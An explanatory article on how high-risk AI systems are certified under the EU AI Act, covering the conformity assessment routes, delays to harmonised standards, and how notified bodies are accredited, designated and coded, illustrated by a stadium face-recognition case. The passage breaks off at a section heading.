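# Notified bodies under the EU AI Act: how high-risk AI systems are certified and what outsiders can learn from a certificate

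## What conformity assessment is and who takes part in it

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, banning a short list of practices, imposing few requirements on most software, and placing its strictest product rules on systems it calls high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives as examples software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs, decides who gets a loan or assists a surgical robot.

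Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale or into use in the EU, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. The provider is the company or public body that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Often the provider carries out the assessment alone, which is called internal control. In other cases an outside organisation must examine the system and, if satisfied, issue a certificate. This organisation is called a notified body because a member state has notified the European Commission of its appointment.

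Conformity assessment under the Act is not compulsory yet. The duties on high-risk systems begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Authorities, standards committees and prospective assessors are now preparing for them.

### The product-law model

The Act's drafters took the procedure from the New Legislative Framework, a 2008 template for EU product law that also underlies the rules for toys, lifts and radio equipment. Under this model, the legislature sets only general requirements, such as the respects in which a product must be safe, and European standardisation organisations write technical standards that fill in the detail. A standard is harmonised once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may also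 ignore the standards and prove compliance some other way.

Manufacturers assess simple products themselves before selling them, but the law may require a third party to assess riskier ones. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), an article by staff of Germany's national accreditation body, describes the eight procedures, lettered A to H, from which the various product laws draw. The procedures differ mainly in how they divide the work between the manufacturer and an outside assessor. Once the assessment is complete, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product, which can then circulate throughout the EU.

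A provider uses the CE marking to indicate that its own AI system conforms, according to the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. No authority awards the marking, though buyers can easily mistake it for an official seal of approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, that body's identification number follows the letters "CE", so buyers can tell that the provider did not assess the system alone.

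Public authorities check products once they are on the market, and they can order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall one. In *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Ashton (2026) reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and that the Commission called market surveillance "insufficient". Those figures cover products of all kinds, and the rate for AI systems may be higher or lower.

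According to Ashton, a 2022 Commission evaluation found that the framework concentrates on the point at which a product first reaches the market, although goods repaired or recycled in a circular economy might need to be assessed again later. The problem is greater for software that its maker updates every few weeks, and the Act tries to address it with duties that apply after sale. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission planned to propose a revision of the framework in the third quarter of that year.

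### Which systems are high-risk, and what they must satisfy

An AI system can be classed as high-risk because of its link to a regulated product or because of its use. The product route depends on Annex I of the Act, which lists existing EU product laws. A system is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and if that law also requires a third party to assess the product. Software that guides a surgical instrument is a clear example.

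Legislators narrowed this route in July 2026. AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Legislators also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already covered vehicles and aircraft. The Act's conformity assessment does not apply directly to Section B products. They follow their own sectoral rules, which are to include equivalent AI requirements.

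A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. These uses raise concerns about fundamental rights as much as physical safety. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already completed.

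Whichever route applies, the requirements stand in Articles 9 to 15:

- The provider identifies the risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and keeps doing so throughout the system's life (Article 9).
- The data for training, validating and testing the system meet quality criteria, which include a search for biases (Article 10).
- The provider draws up technical documentation, a file that describes the system and demonstrates its compliance, before the system goes on the market (Article 11).
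- The system can automatically record events while it runs (Article 12).
- Those who use the system receive instructions, and the system is transparent enough for them to interpret its output (Article 13).
- People can effectively oversee the system and, where necessary, override or stop it. For remote face recognition, with some exceptions for public authorities, at least two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it (Article 14).
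- The system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

The provider must also run a quality management system under Article 17, which is a set of written policies and procedures for how it designs, tests, documents and monitors its AI systems.

### When the duties begin

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves providers unsure how accurate a system must be, and the standards that should reduce this uncertainty are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standardisation organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2025. The organisations missed both dates, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its author updated in October 2026. By then one standard had appeared, on quality management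 systems for AI providers, and the rest were still in development.

Legislators responded by moving the dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives two main reasons: the standards were delayed, and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act relies on. According to the recitals, these problems had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

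The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, sixteen months later than first planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, a year later. The postponement covers the classification of systems as high-risk, the requirements listed above, and the duties of those who make and use the systems. The rules for appointing notified bodies were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2025, so a member state can designate assessors well before any provider has to hire one. The chapter's rules on assessment procedures and certificates have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but nobody has to follow them until the classification rules take effect.

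The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, this exemption applies by type and model. If a provider lawfully sold or put into service a single unit before the deadline, it can keep selling units of the same model without new certification as long as the design stays the same. A company that makes its first sale in November 2027 could therefore supply an unassessed system for years. For software, how long the exemption lasts in practice will depend on which updates count as significant changes.

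The Act's outright prohibitions still apply to older systems. Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must also bring them into compliance by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

### A case at a stadium gate

Suppose that in 2028 a company begins to sell face recognition software for sports grounds, and a football club buys it. Cameras at the gates capture every face in the queue. The software compares each face with photographs on the club's list of banned supporters and alerts a steward to any match. One Saturday it reports a match for a woman who is not on the list, and the steward turns her away.

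The system is high-risk because of how it is used. Point 1(a) of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Statewatch's *Annex I* reprints the wording, which excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who she claims to be, so a turnstile that only matched season-ticket holders to their own tickets would not be covered. Point 1(a) also covers only uses that EU or national law permits. Data protection law heavily restricts face recognition, and the example assumes that this club has a legal basis for it. Because the first sale came after 2 December 2027, the company cannot rely on the grace period.

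The company is the provider, and the club is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. This division matters in the supporter's case because the company built and tested the software, while the club keeps the list, decides where the cameras go and instructs the stewards.

Whether a notified body must examine the system before sale depends on which assessment procedure applies. If an examination is required, the company chooses and pays the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement, in which private bodies assess firms they have contracts with. To address this, the law puts public bodies above the assessors. Each country has only one national accreditation body, which works as a non-profit public authority and attests that an assessment organisation is competent and impartial for a given task. A national notifying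 authority designates the organisation as a notified body, reports it to the Commission and monitors it from then on.

Once the system is in use, a national market surveillance authority oversees it. The authority can investigate the company or the club, and it can have a system corrected or taken off the market. It does not take part in ordinary certification, but it acts as the notified body for some systems used by police or migration authorities.

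The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises some systems instead of the national authority. It supervises systems built on a general-purpose AI model (the kind of model behind a chatbot) when the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. It also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The July 2026 amendment widened this role and added exceptions, including one for AI in Annex I products. When a system supervised by the AI Office needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and has a notified body carry it out on its behalf. The stadium system would come under the AI Office only if its maker had also made the general-purpose model it was built on. Otherwise, the national authority supervises it.

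The supporter is an outside party, meaning someone without the access that an assessor or an authority has. The term does not come from the Act. It also covers the lawyer she might hire, a journalist who hears of several such refusals at the same ground, and a researcher who suspects that the software is wrong more often on some faces than on others.

Even if the system in her case met the Act's requirements when it was assessed, that tells us little about what it did at that gate on that day. If pre-sale tests showed one false alert for every 10,000 faces, and the assessor reasonably accepted this rate, a system working exactly as certified would produce about four false alerts at a match with a crowd of 40,000. Hers may have been one of them.

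Her case may also have another explanation. The club could have attached the wrong photograph to the name of a banned man's wife, or set the software to accept weaker matches than the company had tested. An update might have changed the software's behaviour since the assessment. Or the software might have reported only a weak match, which the steward acted on without the confirmation by two people that Article 14 requires. Test results and technical documentation from before the sale cannot show which explanation is correct. The evidence that could is the system's log for that Saturday, the settings and the list as they stood that afternoon, and whatever the steward remembers.

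## Finding out whether an outside assessor is required

Article 43 of the Act determines whether a provider may assess its own high-risk system or must bring in an outside assessor. A provider should first check whether its system belongs to a regulated product, because product law takes priority. Under a rule that European Union legislators added in July 2026, a system that falls under both Annex III and Section A of Annex I follows the procedure in product law. For example, medical software that infers a patient's mood from her face is both a medical device and an emotion recognition system, so its maker uses the medical device procedure.

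Article 43 then works as follows:

- For products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law, with additions from the AI Act.
- For uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment, education and credit, the provider assesses the system itself.
- For biometric systems, in point 1 of Annex III, the provider may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

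### Assessment by the provider alone

Annex VI describes internal control, in which the provider makes three checks. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. Finally, according to the online guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, the provider confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation. It can then sign the declaration of conformity and add the CE marking.

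Nobody outside the company has to see the file before the sale, although an authority can demand it later. Jacobs and colleagues point out that under this procedure the provider checks its quality management system only once. Annex VI does not require anything like the follow-up audits that a notified body carries out.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Annex I does not apply, because the software does not belong to a regulated product. But point 4 of Annex III covers recruitment, including software that filters applications and evaluates candidates. The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk is unavailable, because under Article 6(3) a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The software profiles candidates because it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their likely performance at work. From 2 December 2027,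 the company must therefore complete internal control before it sells the software. The company's own tests are the only ones required before employers start using it, even if it tends to rank women below equally qualified men.

A tool that only converted CVs into a common format could probably use the exemption, because it performs a narrow procedural task. Its provider would have to write down why the exemption applies, show that reasoning to authorities if asked, and register the tool in an EU database. Tools will not always be this easy to classify. The Commission had released draft guidelines on classification by June 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *EU AI Act* (2026).

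### Biometric systems

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their biometric data. These are the only Annex III uses for which the Act may require a notified body.

A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing) can choose between internal control and a notified body, according to the text reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. If neither exists, the provider must use a notified body, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out. The same applies if the provider has applied a standard only in part, or if common specifications exist and it has not used them. If the Commission has accepted a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body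 only for the restricted part.

The provider can normally pick any notified body. The text on activeMind.legal makes an exception for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. For these, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For national police this is usually the data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. The exception applies only when an outside assessment is required. A company that fully applies harmonised standards can use internal control instead and sell face recognition to the police without any authority examining it first.

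### Where the standards stand

Whether anyone outside the company examines a biometric system therefore depends on the progress of a standards committee. As Pouget, Holtman and Emborg explain in *Standard Setting* (2023, updated in 2025), both courts and authorities apply the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. This presumption is convenient for the maker of the CV tool, but standards can also remove a biometric provider's need for an outside assessor.

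A standard normally passes through six stages. The Commission requests it, and experts in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, write a draft. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, a stage called the enquiry, and later hold a formal vote on the revised text. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. Finally, the Commission checks it against the Act and cites it in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this check as a substantive review. Publication by CEN and CENELEC alone gives no presumption of conformity.

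JTC 21 now works under a faster procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee will then address comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version. This saves time, but the first version may contain faults that national bodies have already pointed out.

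By late 2026 one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, had completed the process. It was still a draft, prEN 18286, when the faster procedure began. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning.

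Other drafts are further from publication. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also called prEN 18228, went to enquiry in May 2026, according to its title page. The cybersecurity draft entered enquiry on 7 May, with publication planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*. The logging draft followed on 28 May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as its planned publication date.

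A biometric provider cannot avoid a notified body by applying EN 18286, the one finished standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard especially to Article 17, on quality management, but the choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the system itself, covering requirements such as accuracy, logging and human oversight. If the duties applied today, every biometric system in point 1 would need a notified body or an authority acting as one.

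This could change before December 2027, though the timetable is tight. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, a logging standard published on schedule at the end of May 2027 would be cited around the start of September, three months before the duties begin. Pouget and colleagues thought providers should ideally have about a year to prepare once standards are finished. JTC 21 has also already missed two deadlines.

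The standards may also be incomplete when they arrive. Pouget and colleagues cite media reports from May 2025 that the first batch would cover only part of the Act's requirements. They add that working groups sometimes drop disputed material so they can finish. Article 43 does not specify what happens if standards cover, say, logging and cybersecurity but not human oversight. Jacobs and colleagues read it strictly to mean that a provider must use a notified body whenever standards are unavailable or not fully applied. On that reading, one missing standard would require an outside assessment. The Commission could fill such a gap with common specifications, but by July 2025 it had not publicly indicated any plan to do so.

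The stadium company's software identifies people at a distance, so it falls under point 1. The buyer is a private club, so no public authority takes the notified body's place. If the Commission has cited standards for all the relevant requirements by 2028, and the company follows them completely, it may assess the software itself. If a standard is missing, or the company departs from one because its own method of measuring false matches seems better, it must hire a notified body, even though the software used at the gate could be identical in either case.

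### Products with their own assessment procedures

The product route is harder to follow because the procedures are spread across many laws. Jacobs and colleagues went through the legislation in Section A of Annex I and built a table of the assessment procedures a manufacturer may use for each type of product. Numbers in the table show which procedures are alternatives and which the manufacturer must combine.

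The paper found that each of the eight lettered modules of EU product law applies to at least some of these products. Medical devices have their own procedures instead. Manufacturers of some recreational boats built to harmonised standards can choose from eight routes, ranging from checking their own production to having an outside body audit their entire quality system. The AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies, in Annex VII, combines an audit of the quality management system with an examination of the technical documentation. It largely resembles module H1, which the paper found only in the laws on lifts and cableways.

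#### Diagnostic imaging software

Software that marks suspected tumours on hospital scans, for example, is itself a medical device, so its provider begins with the Medical Devices Regulation. Software that informs diagnostic decisions generally belongs to class IIa or higher, and manufacturers need a notified body for all of these classes. The tumour-marking software therefore meets both conditions for high-risk status under Annex I, and the Act's requirements will apply to it from 2 August 2028.

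The manufacturer follows a single procedure that covers both the device and its AI requirements. For a device in the highest class, it can choose to have a notified body assess its quality system and technical documentation, or examine a representative device, combined with checks on production. Either way, the notified body must also assess whether the AI requirements are met.

#### A safety part in a lift

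Suppose an AI system uses a camera on a lift's doorway to decide whether the doors can close safely. The system is meant to prevent injury, so it is a safety component under the Act. If it only predicted demand and sent empty lifts to busy floors, it would normally count as performance optimisation and fall outside the definition.

The provider next has to find out whether lift law requires a third party. The Lifts Directive treats certain parts, including safety circuits with electronic components, as separate products. If the door system is one of these, its manufacturer has three options, according to Jacobs and colleagues' table. A notified body can examine the design and then check products at random, examine the design and then approve the quality system for final testing, or approve the manufacturer's full quality system. If the door system is not a separate product, the assessment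 of the whole lift covers it, and that also requires a notified body. The AI is high-risk in both cases, and the Act's requirements become part of the lift assessment from August 2028.

### Products that escape high-risk status

AI in a product is high-risk only if the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. If the manufacturer may assess the product alone, the AI needs no outside check and does not have to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

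Jacobs and colleagues give custom-made medical devices as the most serious example. A manufacturer could make software for one patient that informs a treatment decision in which an error might be fatal. The software would belong to class III, the highest medical risk class, but custom-made devices in that class need a third-party assessment only if they are implantable. AI used as a safety component in this software would therefore not be high-risk under the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this, and they call for an urgent correction, which the July 2026 amendment did not make.

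The amendment narrowed the product route further. A product no longer meets the third-party condition if the law covering it requires an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

A toy manufacturer that follows harmonised toy standards can assess its toy itself, while one that does not must have a notified body examine the design. Read literally, the Act might not treat AI in a toy that follows the standards as high-risk, because the manufacturer does not have to use a third party. Jacobs and colleagues argued against this reading before the amendment. Article 43 lets such a manufacturer avoid a notified body only if it also applies harmonised standards for all the AI requirements, and this condition would be pointless if the toy's AI were not high-risk.

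The amended text supports their argument. Under it, manufacturers of high-risk products keep their right to choose a procedure based on harmonised standards, which implies that a product can be high-risk without needing a notified body. The toy manufacturer must still meet the requirements, and it can avoid the outside assessment only once standards cover all of them.

### The rewritten rule for products

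Jacobs and colleagues also found that many of the product procedures don't require an audit of the manufacturer's quality system. Under module B, for instance, a notified body examines a product's design, and under module C the manufacturer itself ensures that production matches that design. Under module G, the body checks an individual unit. These methods suit products that stay the same after they leave the factory.

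They suit AI less well, according to the paper, because some systems keep learning and others are too opaque for an examiner to reliably predict their behaviour from a single inspection. How the company detects and handles unexpected behaviour then matters as much as the test results. Under the original Article 43(3), a notified body examining such a product had to review the AI system's technical documentation and could run tests, but it had to audit the quality management system only if the product law required it.

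The Commission proposed adding the audit but deleting the provisions on documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the problem, because some manufacturers could then pass with an audit of their organisation and no examination of the AI system itself. For products in Section A, the final amendment keeps the provisions on documentation and tests and adds point 3 of Annex VII, on assessing the quality management system, and point 5, on monitoring it afterwards. If the lift manufacturer chooses a design examination followed by random checks, the notified body must now also audit how the company manages its AI.

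Article 43(3) now requires an assessment of the quality management system, but it does not specify who carries it out when a manufacturer relies on harmonised standards and has no notified body. The recitals stress that manufacturers can keep this option, which is the lightest route. This suggests that they would assess their own quality systems, without an outside audit.

It is also uncertain which AI requirements will apply in full, because the amendment allows the Commission to limit them where a product law already provides equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027 and publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can combine the AI Act with their existing quality and risk management.

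### Machinery and medical devices

The rewritten rule does not cover machinery, because the same amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I. For example, AI that controls lift doors remains under Article 43, but a similar safety system on an escalator falls outside it because an escalator is legally a machine.

The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until there are harmonised standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

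The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside assessment when machine learning with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. The machine's maker can choose a design examination, a check of the individual machine or a full quality assurance procedure. Only the last includes regular audits of the quality system. The amendment requires the Commission to add substantive requirements to the Machinery Regulation, but not to change these procedures. A machine builder may therefore have to run a quality management system for its AI that no outside body audits, a gap that legislators have just closed for lifts.

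In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the medical device laws that would move them to Section B, as happened with machinery. Legislators left them in Section A when they passed the July 2026 amendment, and the reform is still pending. If it passes in that form, the maker of the tumour software would still need a medical notified body, but Article 43 would no longer determine what that body has to examine. The AI requirements would apply to the company through medical device law instead. Until then, manufacturers have to prepare for August 2028 under rules that may not apply by the time they sell their products.

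### The dispute over self-assessment

Most Annex III providers assess themselves for a reason given in recital 125 of the Act. Professional certifiers have experience in product safety, according to the recital, while many AI systems pose different risks. Legislators therefore limited third-party assessment outside product law "at least in an initial phase", with biometrics as the only exception. An organisation that has spent decades testing lifts may have nobody who can judge whether a credit scoring model discriminates. If every provider of hiring, exam or credit software needed a certificate in December 2027, they would compete for a small number of qualified assessors. Products would reach the market late, or assessors would have to work too quickly to find many problems.

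Cost is another argument for limiting third-party assessment, because providers pay for it and a fee that a large company can easily afford could keep a small one out of the market. But legislators can reduce costs without giving up the outside check. The original Act allowed small and medium-sized companies to use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. The July 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger companies. It also let many small and medium-sized companies simplify parts of their quality management system, which only the very smallest could do before. Simplifying the requirements does not increase the number of experts, so the shortage of experts is a better argument than cost for limiting third-party assessment.

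The case against self-assessment is that it applies where fundamental rights are most at stake. A notified body must examine the AI that closes a lift door, but nobody outside the company has to examine software that decides which applicants an employer will interview. Yet failures in the hiring software are harder to discover. Passengers notice when a door hits someone, while a rejected applicant usually sees only her own rejection, and discrimination may become visible only when somebody compares thousands of results. Outsiders are therefore least likely to challenge a self-assessing company on the kind of error that matters most under Annex III.

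How well harmonised standards constrain providers that assess themselves depends on how precise the standards are. Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety, where experts can set a maximum amount of lead and a laboratory can measure it. They doubt that the AI standards will contain similar numerical limits, because AI systems are too varied and the field has too little experience. Under internal control, the provider will instead have to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable, even though it profits from selling the system.

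This weakens the rule for biometric systems in particular. The rule exempts providers that have fully applied the standards from outside examination, yet two companies could follow the same standard and reach different conclusions about how many false matches are acceptable. The rule could also discourage organisations from becoming notified bodies, because they would have to hire biometrics specialists for a market that might shrink as soon as the standards are complete.

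Critics also object to how the standards are made. Pouget and colleagues report complaints that the committees work in private and that technology companies with large budgets dominate them. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write the drafts, which makes it harder for consumer groups and independent academics to take part. Jacobs and colleagues add that scholars still dispute whether technical standards can express fundamental rights requirements.

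A company that assesses its own system is still responsible for it. Authorities can investigate the system later, and, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, the CE marking does not protect the company from product liability. These consequences give companies a reason to be careful, but they usually follow only after someone has discovered a problem.

The shortage of assessors is a good reason to start with a narrow requirement, but it becomes a weaker one as organisations gain experience. Article 43(6) lets the Commission later extend third-party assessment to points 2 to 8 of Annex III by delegated act, without a full new law, though Parliament or the Council can object. The Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence on internal control will not exist until providers have been assessing themselves for some time after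 December 2027. Even then, the Commission will learn little from the providers' own declarations unless market surveillance authorities inspect many of the files and test the systems they describe.

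## How an assessor is accredited, designated and supervised

If the stadium company needs a notified body, it can hire only an organisation that a member state has designated for that kind of system. The organisation usually obtains accreditation before applying to a notifying authority. Articles 28 to 39 of the Act govern the procedure and the supervision that follows.

### Accreditation

Accreditors judge an assessment organisation against the international standards in the EN ISO/IEC 17000 series that suit its work. EN ISO/IEC 17065 is for organisations that certify products, services and processes, 17021-1 is for those that audit management systems, 17020 is for inspection bodies, and 17025 is for testing laboratories.

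When Jacobs and colleagues wrote, neither the EU nor any member state had set a standard for AI assessors. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of national accreditation bodies, publishes a list of preferred standards as non-binding expert advice. For Annex VII, the Act's own procedure for outside assessment, EA prefers ISO/IEC 17065.

A large part of Annex VII is an audit of the provider's quality management system, but the notified body must also examine the technical documentation of a particular AI system. EA regards that examination as product certification, so accreditation to a management-system standard alone would not be enough. An organisation that could only audit management systems might confirm that the stadium company has a procedure for measuring false matches, but be unable to judge whether the measured rate is credible.

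EA's preferences vary more for other product laws. For some products whose manufacturers choose module H, an audit of the full quality system, EA prefers 17021-1, with the added requirement that auditors know the product. In three other cases it prefers 17020, the inspection standard, with no added requirements. When a body accredited under 17020 examines AI in a product covered by Section A of Annex I, the July 2026 amendment now also requires an audit of the AI quality management system, which 17020 was not written for.

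An organisation needs accreditation to become a notified body, but until it is one, it cannot do the work that an accreditor would normally observe. The Dutch accreditation body, the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), gets around this by granting temporary accreditation. Under RvA's *BR001-UK* (2025), its assessors carry out all their usual checks except observing the work. Once the organisation is designated, they observe its first assessment and then examine the file, so the first provider to hire a new notified body may also be taking part in a test of that body. If RvA cannot complete these two checks within a year of the designation, the accreditation lapses automatically.

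Two large certification companies have used the Dutch route. DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that RvA had made it the first organisation accredited for biometric AI under the Act. BSI (2026) announced its own accreditation on 24 March and described it as temporary. Both accreditations cover all three kinds of biometric system in Annex III, so either company might one day assess the stadium software.

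Both announcements also overstate accreditation by presenting it as permission to carry out assessments under the Act, which only designated bodies may do. A temporary accreditation is valid for one year, so BSI's would normally expire in March 2027, almost nine months before any provider has to buy an assessment. To convert it into a regular accreditation, BSI needs a designation and then a client, possibly one that volunteers for assessment before the law requires it.

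### What Article 31 requires

Article 31 sets the conditions for notified bodies. Each must have legal personality and be established in a member state, although Article 39 allows bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU.

The body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, except that the body may use systems it needs for its own operations. They also may not offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. For example, an assessor could not advise the stadium company on how to reduce false matches and then certify the result.

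Article 31 requires a notified body to have permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience in the relevant types of AI, data and computing, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The body may subcontract tasks if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible and needs enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work.

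A notified body's staff must keep what they learn during an assessment confidential, except from the notifying authority or where the law requires disclosure. Without this rule, a company would have good reason to withhold its training data or source code.

The body must also carry appropriate liability insurance, unless the state assumes liability or carries out the assessment itself. Article 31 sets no minimum amount of cover.

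Under Article 32, an organisation that meets a harmonised standard for assessors is presumed to meet the requirements of Article 31 that the standard covers. But EN ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certifiers of every kind of product, so compliance with its general rules is little evidence that an organisation employs anyone who understands face recognition. The accreditor or the notifying authority has to check that separately.

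### From application to notification

An organisation applies in the member state where it is established. It describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it wants to cover, and attaches its accreditation certificate if it has one. Accreditation is the usual way to prove competence, but an applicant without it can submit other evidence.

A country may have several notifying authorities. In Germany, the authorities that already notify assessors under product law are to do so under the AI Act as well, unless the government or legislature decides otherwise, according to the *Notification* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. The Bundesnetzagentur itself notifies assessors for radio equipment. Member states can also have their accreditation body assess and monitor applicants.

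The authority must avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations it assesses, and it may not sell assessments or compete as a consultant. Officials who assessed an applicant may not decide whether to notify it.

If the decision is favourable, the authority submits a notification through the Commission's electronic system. According to the European Union's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024), the notification includes full details of the body's assessment activities, the types of AI system concerned and proof of competence. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it relied on other evidence. The body can start work once this period has passed without an objection. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the authorisation is justified.

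The European Commission publishes the list of notified bodies and their activities, according to its *Article 35* page. Its database of notified bodies under EU product law is called NANDO. Each body has a single identification number, even if member states have notified it under several laws, so the number next to a CE marking does not prove that the body may assess AI. An organisation designated only for lifts would keep the same number if it later gained an AI designation. A careful buyer therefore has to look up what the designation covers.

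### The codes that limit a designation

A designation covers only certain types of AI system. In July 2026 legislators added Annex XIV, a list of codes that applicants and authorities must use to describe a designation's scope. AIP codes refer to the product laws in Section A of Annex I, and AIB codes refer to the three kinds of biometric system. AIH codes describe the underlying technology, and authorities can combine them with AIP or AIB codes.

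The stadium system needs AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. A notified body with AIB 0201 but experience only in voice recognition should not be able to assess it. The same method gives codes for other systems:

| System | Product or use | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at a stadium gate | AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) | AIH 0204 (image and video) |
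| Software that infers callers' moods from their voices | AIB 0203 (emotion recognition) | AIH 0202 (signal and audio) |
| Software that marks suspected tumours on scans | AIP 0111 (medical devices) | AIH 0204 (image and video) |
| Camera system that decides whether lift doors can close | AIP 0104 (lifts) | AIH 0204 (image and video) |

The table also shows how broad the technology codes are. AIH 0204 covers both a camera that detects a hand in a doorway and software that compares a face with thousands of photographs, although testing them requires different data and expertise. The first code narrows the scope, but the authority still has to judge whether the organisation's staff can do the work.

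Agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence) falls under AIH 0401, the code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. But many agents are built on general-purpose models, and systems based on those models have their own code, AIH 0301. The annex has no rule for classifying an agent that fits both descriptions. An authority could sensibly require both codes, because an assessor who can test a chatbot's answers may not know how to test a system that acts over many steps. The Commission can change the list of codes by delegated act as the technology develops.

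### Assessors already working under product law

Many organisations that might assess AI in products are already notified bodies for medical devices, lifts or radio equipment. The amendment lets them use a single application and a unified assessment procedure for designation under the AI Act, but only if the relevant product law provides for this. The authority that handles designations under that law also handles the AI application, unless the member state chooses another. An organisation designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and the resulting designation covers all of those laws.

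Existing notified bodies can also assess high-risk AI in products before they have an AI designation, provided the authority checked four parts of Article 31 as part of their existing notification: independence from the provider, non-involvement in developing or using such systems, professional competence, and sufficient expert staff, including staff with AI experience. A lift inspection body whose authority never checked its AI expertise would have difficulty meeting this condition, even if it had inspected lifts well for decades.

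These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, but it is unclear how long they can keep assessing AI without it. A recital in the European Union's amending regulation describes this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would end about six months before the duties for AI in products begin in August 2028, and would help only manufacturers that sought an early assessment. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, so a body that applied on time could argue that it may continue while the authority considers its application. The article carries more legal weight than the recital, but a manufacturer would take a risk by relying on that argument for a product launch.

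### How many bodies exist, and what delays them

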